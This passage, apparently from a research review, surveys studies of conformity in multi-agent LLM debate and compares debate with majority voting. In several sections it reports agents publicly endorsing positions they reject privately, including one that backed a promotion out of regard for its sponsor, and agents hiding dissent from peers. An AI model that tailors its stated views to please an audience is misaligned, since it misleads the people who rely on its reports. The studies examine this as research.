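Models discriminated by 15 points even when the rebuttal contained no argument. GPT-4o's agents had similarly shown some discrimination after seeing only their peers' answers. Including full reasoning in the rebuttal added only 6 points and made the models give up nearly three times as many right answers.

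The wording of a rebuttal had a much larger effect. "The answer should be C" contains no more evidence than the formal rebuttal with only an answer, yet it persuaded the model 84.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for the formal version. However, the formal version included a request to consider the model's own earlier analysis, which may have made the model less likely to switch.

The quality of the arguments had some influence. Kim and Khashabi had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. Successful rebuttals scored on average 0.9 points higher than the original argument, and failed ones scored 2.6 points lower. The difference is modest, since scores typically varied by about 7 points, and Gemini may itself have favored polished writing.

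The quality of the arguments affected Llama's answers too, but a single added sentence could matter more. Kumarappan and Mujoo showed it three unsigned arguments for a wrong answer. Llama switched to that answer on 36% of questions when the arguments were persuasive and on 10% when they were deliberately nonsensical. Adding a closing line that said all three agreed on the answer raised these figures to 81% and 46%, so nonsense with the line changed more answers than persuasive arguments without it. Much of the increase came from naming the answer outright, since closing the persuasive arguments with "The correct answer is X" instead produced a rate of 70%. Reasons also added little when a lone dissenter gave the right answer. A dissenter who merely stated it gave Llama 80 to 90% of the protection of one who argued for it.

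On this evidence, the models respond to the quality of arguments, but numbers, wording and labels often have a larger effect on whether they switch. Most of these tests gave the model little or no room to check an argument before it answered. Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity in the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, so models that reason at length may judge arguments better than these figures suggest.

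## Whether the agent changed its mind or only its statement

Asch could ask his students afterwards what they had really thought. An AI instance doesn't exist outside the debate, so it has nowhere else to keep a private opinion. Deleting the debate from its context removes the debate's effect, whether the agent gave in or followed a flawless proof.

One way to define a change of mind for such a system is by what the context does to its answers. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, speak of a belief shift when a model answers a question $x$ differently after a context $c$ has built up:

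$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \;\to\; p(y \mid x, c).$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $\varnothing$ is an empty context. In one experiment, pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions, then answered the original question again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. The models also did tasks in which each choice of tool implied a position. In these tasks, GPT-5 shifted in 40.6% of cases and Claude in 40.0%, so Claude's actions changed more often than its stated views did.

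This definition does not distinguish capitulation from persuasion, since both make the answer depend on the debate. It can also count changes that no argument caused. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) reports that even a neutral conversation before a task substantially changed how agents behaved. A fair test would therefore compare an agent that has read arguments with one that has read neutral text, rather than one that has read nothing.

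Three kinds of evidence can show more than a changed answer does:

- A private answer with the debate in view. If it differs from the public answer, what the agent says depends on who will read it.
- An answer in a fresh conversation. This shows whether the model knew the fact to begin with, but not whether the debate convinced anyone.
- A reading of internal activations, the numbers that a model computes in its layers on the way to each word. They can show what information the model has available while it writes something else.

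### A premise that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) first searched an agent's activations for its own answer at the moment it stated someone else's. To check the method, they had a coordinator tell agents which multiple-choice letter to report regardless of their own view, so that the stated and preferred answers were known to differ. The method ranked the agent's own letter first in 0 of 1,000 cases. It also rarely found the original letter in agents that had given in to peers, but because it had missed the known discrepancies, this result can't show that those agents were sincerely convinced.

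Ni and Zou then looked for a premise instead of an answer. Their questions took two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The agent has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid, but nobody in the conversation ever writes "Spain". The experiment ran as follows:

1. The agent answers alone and says Madrid.
2. Three scripted peers all say Rome, which is the right answer to a similar question about another country.
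3. A moderator asks the agent to answer again.
4. At the point where the new answer begins, the researchers check whether the agent's activations still represent Spain.

They used only facts the model knew, and continued only if it had answered correctly in the first step.

To read the activations they used the Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic had introduced earlier in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each layer $\ell$, a model holds a long list of numbers, $h_\ell$, for its current position in the text. The list in the final layer converts directly into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, but the lists in earlier layers don't. The lens estimates how a small change in an earlier layer would affect the final one, averaged over many texts and over later positions in each text:

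$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. An older method, the logit lens, reads earlier layers as if they used the final layer's format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the new lens as imperfect, partly because it covers only concepts that fit in a single vocabulary entry.

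Ni and Zou measured how often the unstated step was among the lens's top 100 entries, out of at least 128,000, and subtracted how often an unrelated place was. A score of 0 means that the agent represented Spain no more often than the unrelated place. These are the scores for agents that gave in:

| Model | Gave in | Score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
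| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When their first answer was in view, three of the four models clearly represented their original premise while stating the group's answer. The logit lens scored no higher than 0.06 on the same records. Giving in did weaken the premise. Compared with its score on the same questions when peers had backed the right answer, the premise's score after giving in was 89% as high in Qwen3.5-4B, but only 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

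The agent's first answer normally stayed in its context, so the word "Madrid" might have led the model to represent Spain. Ni and Zou therefore repeated the test, replacing that answer with a note that the agent had submitted one. In all four models, including Llama, agents that gave in still represented the premise, so the models can work it out from the question alone.

That makes the result harder to interpret as dissent. Someone whose friends had sincerely convinced them that the answer was Rome would probably still think of Spain when they read the words "Sagrada Familia". But reading the question isn't always enough to make an agent represent the premise. When the coordinator told agents what to state, the score was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and no more than 0.04 in the other models, although the agents could still read the question. Agents that gave in seem to have kept working on the question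 in a way that agents told what to state did not. The control also shows that a score near zero isn't evidence that an agent has abandoned its premise, since the agent may never have computed it. Ni and Zou say that "dissent" in their title refers to "a represented premise, not a belief".

If the original premise still influences an agent that has given in, strengthening it should bring back the original answer. Ni and Zou tested this by adding the lens's direction for that premise to the agent's activations. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added the direction for an unrelated place. In Qwen3.6-27B the figures were 19% and 9%, and in Gemma and Llama the intervention had no effect. They chose the best intervention strength after seeing the results, so the effect needs to be replicated.

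The high score for Qwen3.5-4B comes from only 54 agents. The example with the capital is also unusual, because agents hardly ever gave in on such questions. None did in three of the models, and 14 did in the fourth. The findings come mostly from questions about people's birthplaces and universities.

### Agents that object off the record

Private answers are easier to collect than activations, and researchers can collect them even from models whose internals they can't inspect. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents roles in a workplace, a legislature or a university and had them discuss a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to promote someone. On each turn, an agent gave its position publicly and "off the record", in a reply the prompt described as confidential. The agent wrote both replies from the same conversation history,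 but only the public one was added to it.

The study covered ten models and 750 discussions. With no added pressure, the public and private positions of the agent under study differed in 2.8% of turns. When the prompt gave that agent a reason to please the other one, such as an earlier favour or a future grant, they differed in 39.9%. When the prompt instead added background that supported the agent's own role, they differed in 0.5%, so a longer prompt did not cause the increase. The gap varied by model, from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

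In some of the private replies, agents explained why their public and private statements differed. One agent had publicly supported a promotion, but said off the record that the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient and that it had gone along with the committee partly out of regard for its sponsor.

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn that the off-the-record channel gives no privileged access to what a model believes. A promise of confidentiality is a cue, and a model may give a franker answer because people in stories speak frankly in private. The gap between the two answers shows that the agent's stated position depends on its audience, but not which position is real, or whether either is.

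*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) studied larger groups. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents discussed a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. The prompts gave 16 of them a private opinion against the policy and 4 a private opinion in favour. The share of opponents who conformed in public ranged from 64% with GPT-4o-mini to 94% with Kimi-K2.7.

The prompts had told opponents of the policy that other people seemed to support it and to try to fit in. When YS removed both instructions, conformity still ranged from 52% to 92%, so agents weren't just obeying them. DeepSeek V4 Pro conformed more often without the instructions (89% of the time) than with them (79%).

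However, YS asked for the private opinions before the discussion began, in a separate context. The answers confirm that the agents had taken on their assigned opinions, but not that they still held them afterwards. The scoring also counted any public statement that didn't lean against the policy as conformity, including neutral ones. But human raters who checked a sample found more conformity than the automatic scoring did, so the scoring probably didn't inflate the result.

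### A false answer that agents rarely voice

In the studies by Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues and YS, agents agreed in public and disagreed in private. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang and colleagues found the reverse. Ten agents running on the same model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. In some discussions, one or three of them kept repeating the same plausible falsehood. After every round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents the question. The experiment covered six models and 143 questions.

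When no participant repeated a falsehood, 0.6% of the agents ended with the false answer. When one participant repeated it, 44.8% of the other agents ended with it, and when three did, 60.5% ended with it. Across all rounds with three such participants, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%.

What agents said publicly depended on what they answered in private:

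| Public message about the false claim | When the private answer was false |
|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 34% |
| Ignored it | 37% |
| Hedged | 21% |
| Rejected it | 7% |

Agents that gave the true answer in private rejected the false claim in 62% of their turns and endorsed it in 2%. Agents that gave the false answer in private mostly kept it out of the chat. For example, in a discussion about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, one agent privately gave the false answer both before and after its turn. In the chat, it only remarked on how many others had said Amsterdam, the correct answer, and asked what might explain the difference.

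Of the false answers recorded after a round, 88% were already false before it. This suggests that most mismatches between agents' statements and their recorded answers did not come from agents speaking first and changing their minds later in the same round.

A more serious objection is that agents may have been summarising the discussion, since the private question told them to draw on it. Huang and colleagues tested this by returning to the saved conversations and asking each agent which answer it believed, adding that it was free to disagree with the discussion. Agents kept 86% of their false answers and went back to the true one in 9% of cases. They could also tell their own answer from the group's. Among those that said the group had settled on the false answer, 14% gave the true answer as their own.

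The wording mattered for some models. With Gemma, asking for the agent's own view reduced the share that ended on the false answer from 70% to 55%, but it made no difference with Mistral.

### When the private answer moves too

When a group agrees in public, some agents may have adopted the majority's answer while others privately keep their own. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. They gave agents different clues to a problem and collected a public and a private answer from each agent in every round. Among cases where an agent's previous private answer differed from the visible majority's, the withholding rate $c$ is the share in which the agent publicly stated the majority's answer. Among those, the internalisation rate $a$ is the share in which the agent's new private answer also matched the majority's.

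The name "withholding" is a little misleading, because it also covers agents whose private answer changed. For example, if $c$ is 60% and $a$ is 50%, agents hide their disagreement on 30% of occasions and give it up on another 30%.

The distinction affects whether a group can recover from a shared mistake. In a simplified model by Mansuri and colleagues, nearly everyone starts with the wrong answer, and each round multiplies the small share that is privately right by

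$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much more often agents that see disagreement move to the right answer than away from it. The correct minority grows if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which requires

$$c < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, agents can withhold disagreement on up to about 55% of occasions before the right answer disappears. If they never internalise what they say, so that $a = 0$, the limit rises to 100%. This is because silent dissenters slow the group down but can still speak up in a later round, while agents that have privately adopted the wrong answer no longer have any disagreement to voice. The formula leaves out the effect of an agent revealing a decisive clue, and the real groups recovered more often than it predicted.

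Among the nine models tested, those that reason at length before answering followed the majority in public less often. When they did follow it, their private answer was more likely to change too. In a follow-up with four models, only GPT-4o-mini showed a real gap between its public and private answers. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, mostly gave the same answer in both. So not all language models show this gap, and there may be little hidden disagreement in some of the newer ones.

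### Why the gaps point in opposite directions

The studies put agents under different kinds of pressure and measured different things:

| Study | Pressure | Question | What counted as private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and Zou | Three unanimous peers | A fact the model knew | A premise in the activations |
| Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues | A colleague worth pleasing | A decision, with an assigned role | A reply described as confidential |
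| YS | Apparent support for a policy | An assigned opinion | An answer before the discussion |
| Huang and colleagues | Three of ten repeating a falsehood | A fact the model often knew | An answer after each round |

Huang and colleagues explain their result by citing research on people, which found that majorities mainly produce public compliance, while persistent minorities change private judgement more than public behaviour. This explanation fits the direction of the gap, but the three participants didn't remain a small minority for long. An agent's chance of adopting the false answer in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent had adopted it to 66% when at least five had. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the influence of a minority from that of a growing majority.

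The type of question probably matters as much. Other agents' statements about a painter's birthplace are evidence that can change an agent's private answer. An assigned opinion, however, stays in the prompt throughout the discussion. When a researcher asks for it privately, the agent only has to repeat it, so almost any public concession will make its public and private answers differ.

The studies also count public agreement differently. If an agent avoids the subject, YS counts it as conforming, whereas Huang and colleagues count it as not endorsing the claim. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents with a false private answer hedged on the claim or ignored it in 58% of their messages. The YS rule would count those agents as going along with the falsehood in public too, and most of the gap would disappear.

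The results from activations don't contradict this. A private answer is also a statement, so an agent could give a false one and still represent the premise of the right answer.

### What an apology or a consensus shows

When an agent apologises and explains its new answer, the explanation is weak evidence of why it switched. Batra and colleagues had agents choose an answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to switch, 65% already chose the answer they would later argue for, compared with 22% of those that switched while reflecting alone. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 49% and 13% for Gemma-4-E4B.

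So in roughly half of the switches or more, the agent had settled on its new answer before it started writing its justification. It may still have been persuaded rather than giving in, because it had just read its peers' reasoning and could have accepted a sound argument as it read. Peers' reasoning moved Qwen's preference about twice as much as their bare answers did.

A public concession does help predict the agent's later private answer. Huang and colleagues looked at agents that privately had the right answer and spoke first in a round. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 28% gave the false answer in private after the round, compared with 2% of those that corrected it. Conceding may have changed some agents' answers, or those agents may already have been wavering. Either way, most of the agents that conceded did not give the false answer in private afterward.

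Counting agreement in a transcript can overstate or understate how many agents changed their minds. An agent may endorse a claim in the discussion but reject it in private, or adopt a claim it never endorsed. Agents also misjudge what the rest of the group privately thinks. After the discussions run by YS, three models' average estimates of how much of the group privately opposed the policy ranged from 42% to 66%, when the true figure was 80%.

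The answers in agents' activations aren't necessarily more accurate than the ones they state. Ni and Zou let three copies of each model debate freely, then compared a vote on their stated answers with a vote on the answers that ranked highest in their activations. After the first exchange, the stated vote was at least as accurate as the activation vote in all four models. For Qwen3.6-27B, the stated vote was 78% accurate and the activation vote 70%. Over the next two rounds, that model's stated vote fell to 30% and then rose to 44%, while its activation vote stayed between 66% and 69%. Conformity doesn't explain the fall, because only 2 of the 648 agents that had been right adopted a peer's answer, while 414 switched to answers that none of their peers had given.

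## Whether debate raises accuracy beyond a vote

A group of agents can vote on their first answers without debating. Debate is worth the extra computation only if the group is right more often afterward. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the vote after debate was no more accurate than the vote after agents revised their answers privately.

Choi, Zhu and Li, who also ran the experiment on identity labels, proved in *Debate or Vote* (2025) that if agents treat each other's answers in a certain simple way, debate does not change any agent's expected accuracy. The proof gives a reason to expect little from the conversation.

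### Agents that only count answers

In their model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer, and a higher count means a stronger belief. Each round has three steps:

1. Every agent picks an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to its counts.
2. It sees which answers its neighbours picked. Its neighbours are the agents whose answers it can read, including itself.
3. For each neighbour's answer, it adds one to its count for that answer.

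Write $a$ for an agent's count for the right answer and $S$ for the total of all its counts, so that its belief in the right answer is $p = a/S$. If it has $m$ neighbours and $C$ of them pick the right answer, its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{a + C}{S + m}.$$

If the neighbours are on average as likely to be right as the agent is, the expected value of $C$ is $mp$. Since $a = pS$,

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{pS + mp}{S + m} = p.$$

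Mathematicians call a sequence like this a martingale. Whatever has happened so far, its expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. Five neighbours, each right 60% of the time, add on average 3 right answers and 2 wrong ones, which brings the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 60%. In a single debate the belief could rise to 80%, if all five neighbours are right, or fall to 30%, if all five are wrong, but the rises and falls cancel out over many debates.

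The calculation uses only averages, so the neighbours' errors don't have to be independent. Five copies that always make the same mistakes also add three right answers on average. For two copies, zero discrimination meant zero expected gain. The theorem extends that earlier result to larger groups and any number of rounds.

The theorem covers only each agent's accuracy, and debate can still lower the accuracy of the majority vote. On a question with two options, five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a right majority 68% of the time. If they then debate for one round by the counting rule and vote again, the majority is right only 67% of the time, even though each agent is still right 60% of the time. This happens because all five add the same answers to their counts, so mostly wrong answers in the first round pull them all in the wrong direction.

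The larger the group, the more accuracy it can lose if its agents stop answering independently. A vote among 101 independent agents of this kind would be right about 98% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that the accuracy of a vote approaches 100% as the group grows, provided each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding voters makes the group more likely to be wrong.

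### Which assumptions are realistic

The agents in the model see only each other's answers. In ordinary peer debate they also see the reasoning, as they did in the debates that Choi and colleagues ran, where the prompts included the other agents' full responses. Reading that reasoning can help an agent find the faulty step in its own work, and one sound argument could outweigh four answers given without reasons. But when Hao and colleagues let GPT-4o agents read their peers' reasoning, beneficial and harmful switches rose by similar amounts. The model's conclusion can therefore be nearly right even though it leaves out the reasoning.

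The model also gives every answer the same weight. If right answers counted double, the 60% agent's expected belief would rise to 68% after a round with five independent neighbours, whereas it would fall to 51% if wrong answers counted double. Copies of a real language model probably don't weigh all answers equally. GPT-4o's 9 points of discrimination in the experiment by Hao and colleagues amount to a small bias towards the truth. A model easily swayed by confident errors would have the opposite bias.

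The assumption that neighbours are as accurate as the agent fits copies of one model well. Copies given the same prompt start equally accurate, and their counts stay identical if every copy reads all the others' answers. If each copy reads only some of the others' answers, the counts diverge after the first round, and the theorem may no longer hold exactly.

The assumption fails from the start for groups of different models. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 against it starts at 60%. Its belief would rise to 70% on average among five neighbours that are right 80% of the time, and fall to 50% among five that are right 40% of the time. The group's average belief can still be a martingale if everyone reads everyone else and all agents start with the same total count, because the weaker agents then gain on average what the stronger ones lose.

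Finally, the agents in the model never rework the problem. A real agent gets another attempt in each round, and that alone can raise or lower its accuracy.

### A theorem in favour of debate

By contrast, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that, under their assumptions, debate is more likely to produce the right answer than a vote on the initial answers.

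Their agents try to work out the right way to understand the question, which the paper calls the true concept. In the concert problem, one concept is that the reported audience is 120% of the true one, and another is that the true audience is 80% of the reported one. An agent updates its belief in each concept $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x \mid \theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta),$$

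where $x$ is the question and $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the agents' responses. The theorem assumes that the true concept leads to right answers more often than any other, and that the question itself fits it best. It also assumes that agents respond independently once the concept is fixed, and that at least one first response fits the true concept better than any other. This last response is the "seed".

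Unlike in the counting model, a response's weight can depend on its content. If an agent thinks the two readings of the concert problem are equally likely, it might then read a solution that is four times as likely to come from someone with the right reading as from someone with the wrong one. The odds become four to one, so its belief in the right reading rises from 50% to 80%. One good argument could convert a whole group this way.

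The proof has two weak points. First, it assumes that the presence of a seed is enough to move beliefs towards the truth in every round. But if an agent reads the seed and two wrong solutions, each four times as likely under the wrong reading as under the right one, its belief in the right reading falls to 20%. Its belief would have fallen further without the seed, but it still ends up lower than it started.

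The second problem is that the proof assumes the first vote is at most as accurate as the average agent, apart from "minor discrepancies" that become negligible in large groups. But when independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the vote is more accurate than the average agent by 8 percentage points in a group of five and 38 in a group of 101. An improvement in the average agent therefore shows that debate beats a vote only if it is larger than what the vote already gains by combining independent answers.

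Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, find the two theorems compatible. On their reading, debate among symmetric agents neither raises nor lowers accuracy on average, but it corrects errors when something breaks the symmetry. The simplest example is a correct seed.

However, the two cases can't differ only in whether some agent starts with the right answer. Among five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time, at least one starts with the right answer in 99% of debates, yet the counting model still predicts no average gain. For debate to raise accuracy, a right response must also sway the other agents more than a wrong one does. Choi and colleagues rule this out by giving every answer equal weight, while Hu and colleagues allow it by treating a response's content as evidence. They therefore disagree about how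 well agents can tell right responses from wrong ones, which experiments can measure.

### Five agents, with and without debate

Choi and colleagues tested their prediction with five copies each of two small models on seven sets of questions, from arithmetic to medicine. These are the average accuracies when every agent could read all the others:

| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
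|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

The vote was more accurate than debate overall and used less compute. But with Qwen, the vote's whole lead came from two sets of maths problems. On one of them, arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other five sets, debate matched the vote or beat it by up to 3 points. With Llama, the vote did better on five of the seven sets. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate and a vote scored within about a point of each other on each of four sets.

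Choi and colleagues also checked whether the average agent's accuracy stayed constant, as a martingale's expected value should, and they describe it as essentially flat over five rounds. But their figures seem to start after the agents first exchanged answers, which hides a large drop. A single Qwen got 81% of the arithmetic problems right, while the five debating copies averaged 54% in the first recorded round. On school word problems, the figures were 87% and 77%. The counting model predicts no such drop, so something in the debates made Qwen worse at maths. The experiment limited each response to 512 tokens, and truncated responses may account for some of the drop.

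How researchers extract an agent's final answer can also decide which method wins. With the procedure from the original study by Du and colleagues, debate beat the vote on school word problems by 75% to 67%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to put their final answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94% to 89%. Some of debate's advantage in early studies may therefore have come from misread answers, although this check used Qwen, not GPT-3.5, which Du and colleagues tested.

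Hu and colleagues got better results from debate when they used it to evaluate other models' work, such as deciding which of two replies follows an instruction better. Seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds. Debate scored higher than a vote on the copies' first answers in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in six, and the same in one. It raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on all six sets of tasks, by up to 4 points, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by almost 8 points on one of its four sets. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the debates used far more model responses than the votes.

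On one set, by the second round, in most groups either all seven agents were right or all seven were wrong. Agents that follow one another produce this pattern whether or not they follow the better argument.

### Groups of stronger and weaker models

Wynn and colleagues tested whether stronger models lift weaker ones or weaker ones drag them down. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and had each group debate for two rounds. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Each entry gives the accuracy of the vote before and after debate:

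| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

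Across the ten groups, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons and raised it in nine. Accuracy fell for every group on the common-sense questions but rose for six of the ten on school maths, perhaps because a wrong calculation is easier to expose than a wrong judgement about what usually happens. Each score averages five samples of 100 questions, with standard errors of about two points. Many of the smaller changes could therefore be due to chance, but the 12-point fall for one Llama and two Mistrals on MMLU is too large to be.

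Debate raised the mixed trio's MMLU accuracy from 57.8% with a vote to 63.4%, but voting was a poor way to use that group. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. The two weaker models could outvote it, and debate recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy lost by giving all three equal votes. Similarly, Llama alone scored 55.6%, nearly twice what a group of Llama and two Mistrals scored after debate.

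Wynn and colleagues' charts of how agents switched answers show that most agents that started with a wrong answer never corrected it. Switches from a right answer to a wrong one were also more common in the second round than in the first. Some agents kept a right answer at first but gave it up when the disagreement continued.

### Votes with the same number of responses

A vote on the agents' first answers uses less compute than a debate, so a vote that is less accurate than debate might be more accurate if given the same compute. Three agents that answer and then debate for two rounds produce nine responses, so the fair comparison is a vote among nine independent responses. If each response is right 60% of the time on a two-option question, a majority vote of three is right 65% of the time and a majority vote of nine is right 73% of the time. Debate would have to add 8 points to the accuracy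 of the three-response vote to match the nine-response vote. The gap is smaller for real copies of a model because they share mistakes.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 open-weight models, the largest with 109 billion parameters. Several of the models reason at length before answering.

| Questions | One agent | Debate, nine responses | Vote, nine responses |
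|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single agent on every set except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. The difference between debate and the larger vote was statistically significant only on CommonsenseQA, where the vote did better. Comparing debate with one agent, as some early studies did, would have made debate look successful.

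Debate did correct mistakes in these experiments. Beneficial switches occurred in 7.6% of all cases and harmful ones in 4.0%, whereas Wynn and colleagues saw more harmful switches than beneficial ones in their groups. In ten mixed teams, a vote on the first answers was 84.6% accurate, and one exchange of responses raised this to 87.2%. Further rounds brought no additional improvement. Under the counting model, accuracy would not have improved at all, so the agents were probably giving right answers slightly more weight or benefiting from a second attempt. Across the wider experiment, however, extra independent answers helped at least as much as debate did.

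Mixing models did not change the result. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a nine-response vote among the same models. Debate scored 1.0 points lower, with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 1.6. Debate's only significant win was 2.8 points on MMLU, in five-agent teams that included two copies of their weakest model.

Even with nine responses on each side, debate takes more compute than a vote because debating agents also read one another's messages. Debating agents wrote about as much text as voting agents but processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) generalizes from this overhead. If every agent has a fixed number of tokens, and each message from its $n-1$ peers takes up $m$ of them, debate leaves it $(n-1)m$ fewer tokens for its own reasoning. As long as extra reasoning never lowers accuracy,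 independent sampling with a vote does at least as well as debate, unless reading peers raises the best accuracy an agent could reach, however long it reasoned alone.

Long transcripts can also distort the comparison. In the first version of their experiment, Ferreira and colleagues found that debate scored 1.8 points below a matched vote. Some reasoning models had written so much that the transcript filled their context window, and they returned empty answers, which were scored as wrong. On one set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% with a small window and 82% with a large one. After the researchers reran the affected debates, the overall gap shrank to less than a tenth of a point.

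### What a vote leaves to gain

A vote can't recover a right answer that only a minority holds, but debate in principle could. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) found that the majority was right in 74.3% of 1,754 debates among three different models. Siding with the minority whenever it alone was right would have raised accuracy to 84.3%. Nobody can do that without knowing the answers, so this 10-point gain is an upper limit, but it is far larger than debate's gains in the equal-compute comparisons.

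Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Debate Helps* that debate can capture some of this gain only if an agent proposes the right answer to a question that the vote gets wrong, and the group then recognises it. In their tests with matched budgets, groups whose members were selected to cover each other's gaps were more accurate. But choosing better members doesn't by itself make a group better at recognising a right answer, and it can also improve a vote.

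Other comparisons at equal compute have mixed results. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate slightly outperforms voting on average among open-weight models, with many gains and losses cancelling out. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, cites evidence that debate is more accurate at some compute budgets and voting at others.

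Few of these tests involve current reasoning models, and equal-compute tests of the strongest models of 2026 are especially scarce. Results from Llama-4-Scout, the largest model in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, are a small hint that larger models might do better. When its copies played sharply different characters, they beat a matched vote by 4 points on MMLU and 2 on CommonsenseQA. Such role-playing lowered accuracy in most of the smaller models.

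Ferreira and colleagues chose smaller models partly because frontier models make too few mistakes on standard benchmarks for debate to correct. A useful test would need harder questions and agents that still change their minds. Qian had groups of recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debate 50 opinion questions. In at least 92% of comparisons, an agent's final choice matched its first. If these models are equally unlikely to change their answers on factual questions, debate will rarely change the result of a vote.

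## Does a judge who hears both sides get closer to the truth?

When only one agent in a group has the right answer, a majority vote loses it. A judge can still choose that answer if the agent makes the better case for it. The hope that judges will do so rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which depends on four premises:

1. The case for a false answer has a flaw that the opponent can find.
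2. The opponent has a reason to expose it.
3. The judge recognises the flaw when the opponent points it out.
4. The case for the true answer fits within the debate.

The concert problem meets all four conditions. If an agent defends 38.4 before a judge who can't do algebra, its opponent can reply that adding 20% to 38.4 gives about 46, but the concertgoer reported 48. The opponent wins by saying this, the judge needs only a calculator to confirm it, and the objection takes one sentence. On harder questions, any of the four can fail.

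### Opponents that miss the flaw or let it pass

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a debater may fail to notice that its opponent's answer is false. Many experimenters avoid this problem by assigning each debater an answer to defend. One debater then argues for the true answer even if both copies believe the false one, but it has to argue against its own belief.

A model may be less persuasive when it argues against its own view. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave the same answer when the question was reworded. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, then debated one another on both sides of each question before a weaker judge,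 Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four won more often when they defended the view they had given.

Debaters were less persuasive when they argued against their own view, even though those arguments looked better. GPT-5 read pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, without knowing which one matched the model's view. It rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the other side more.

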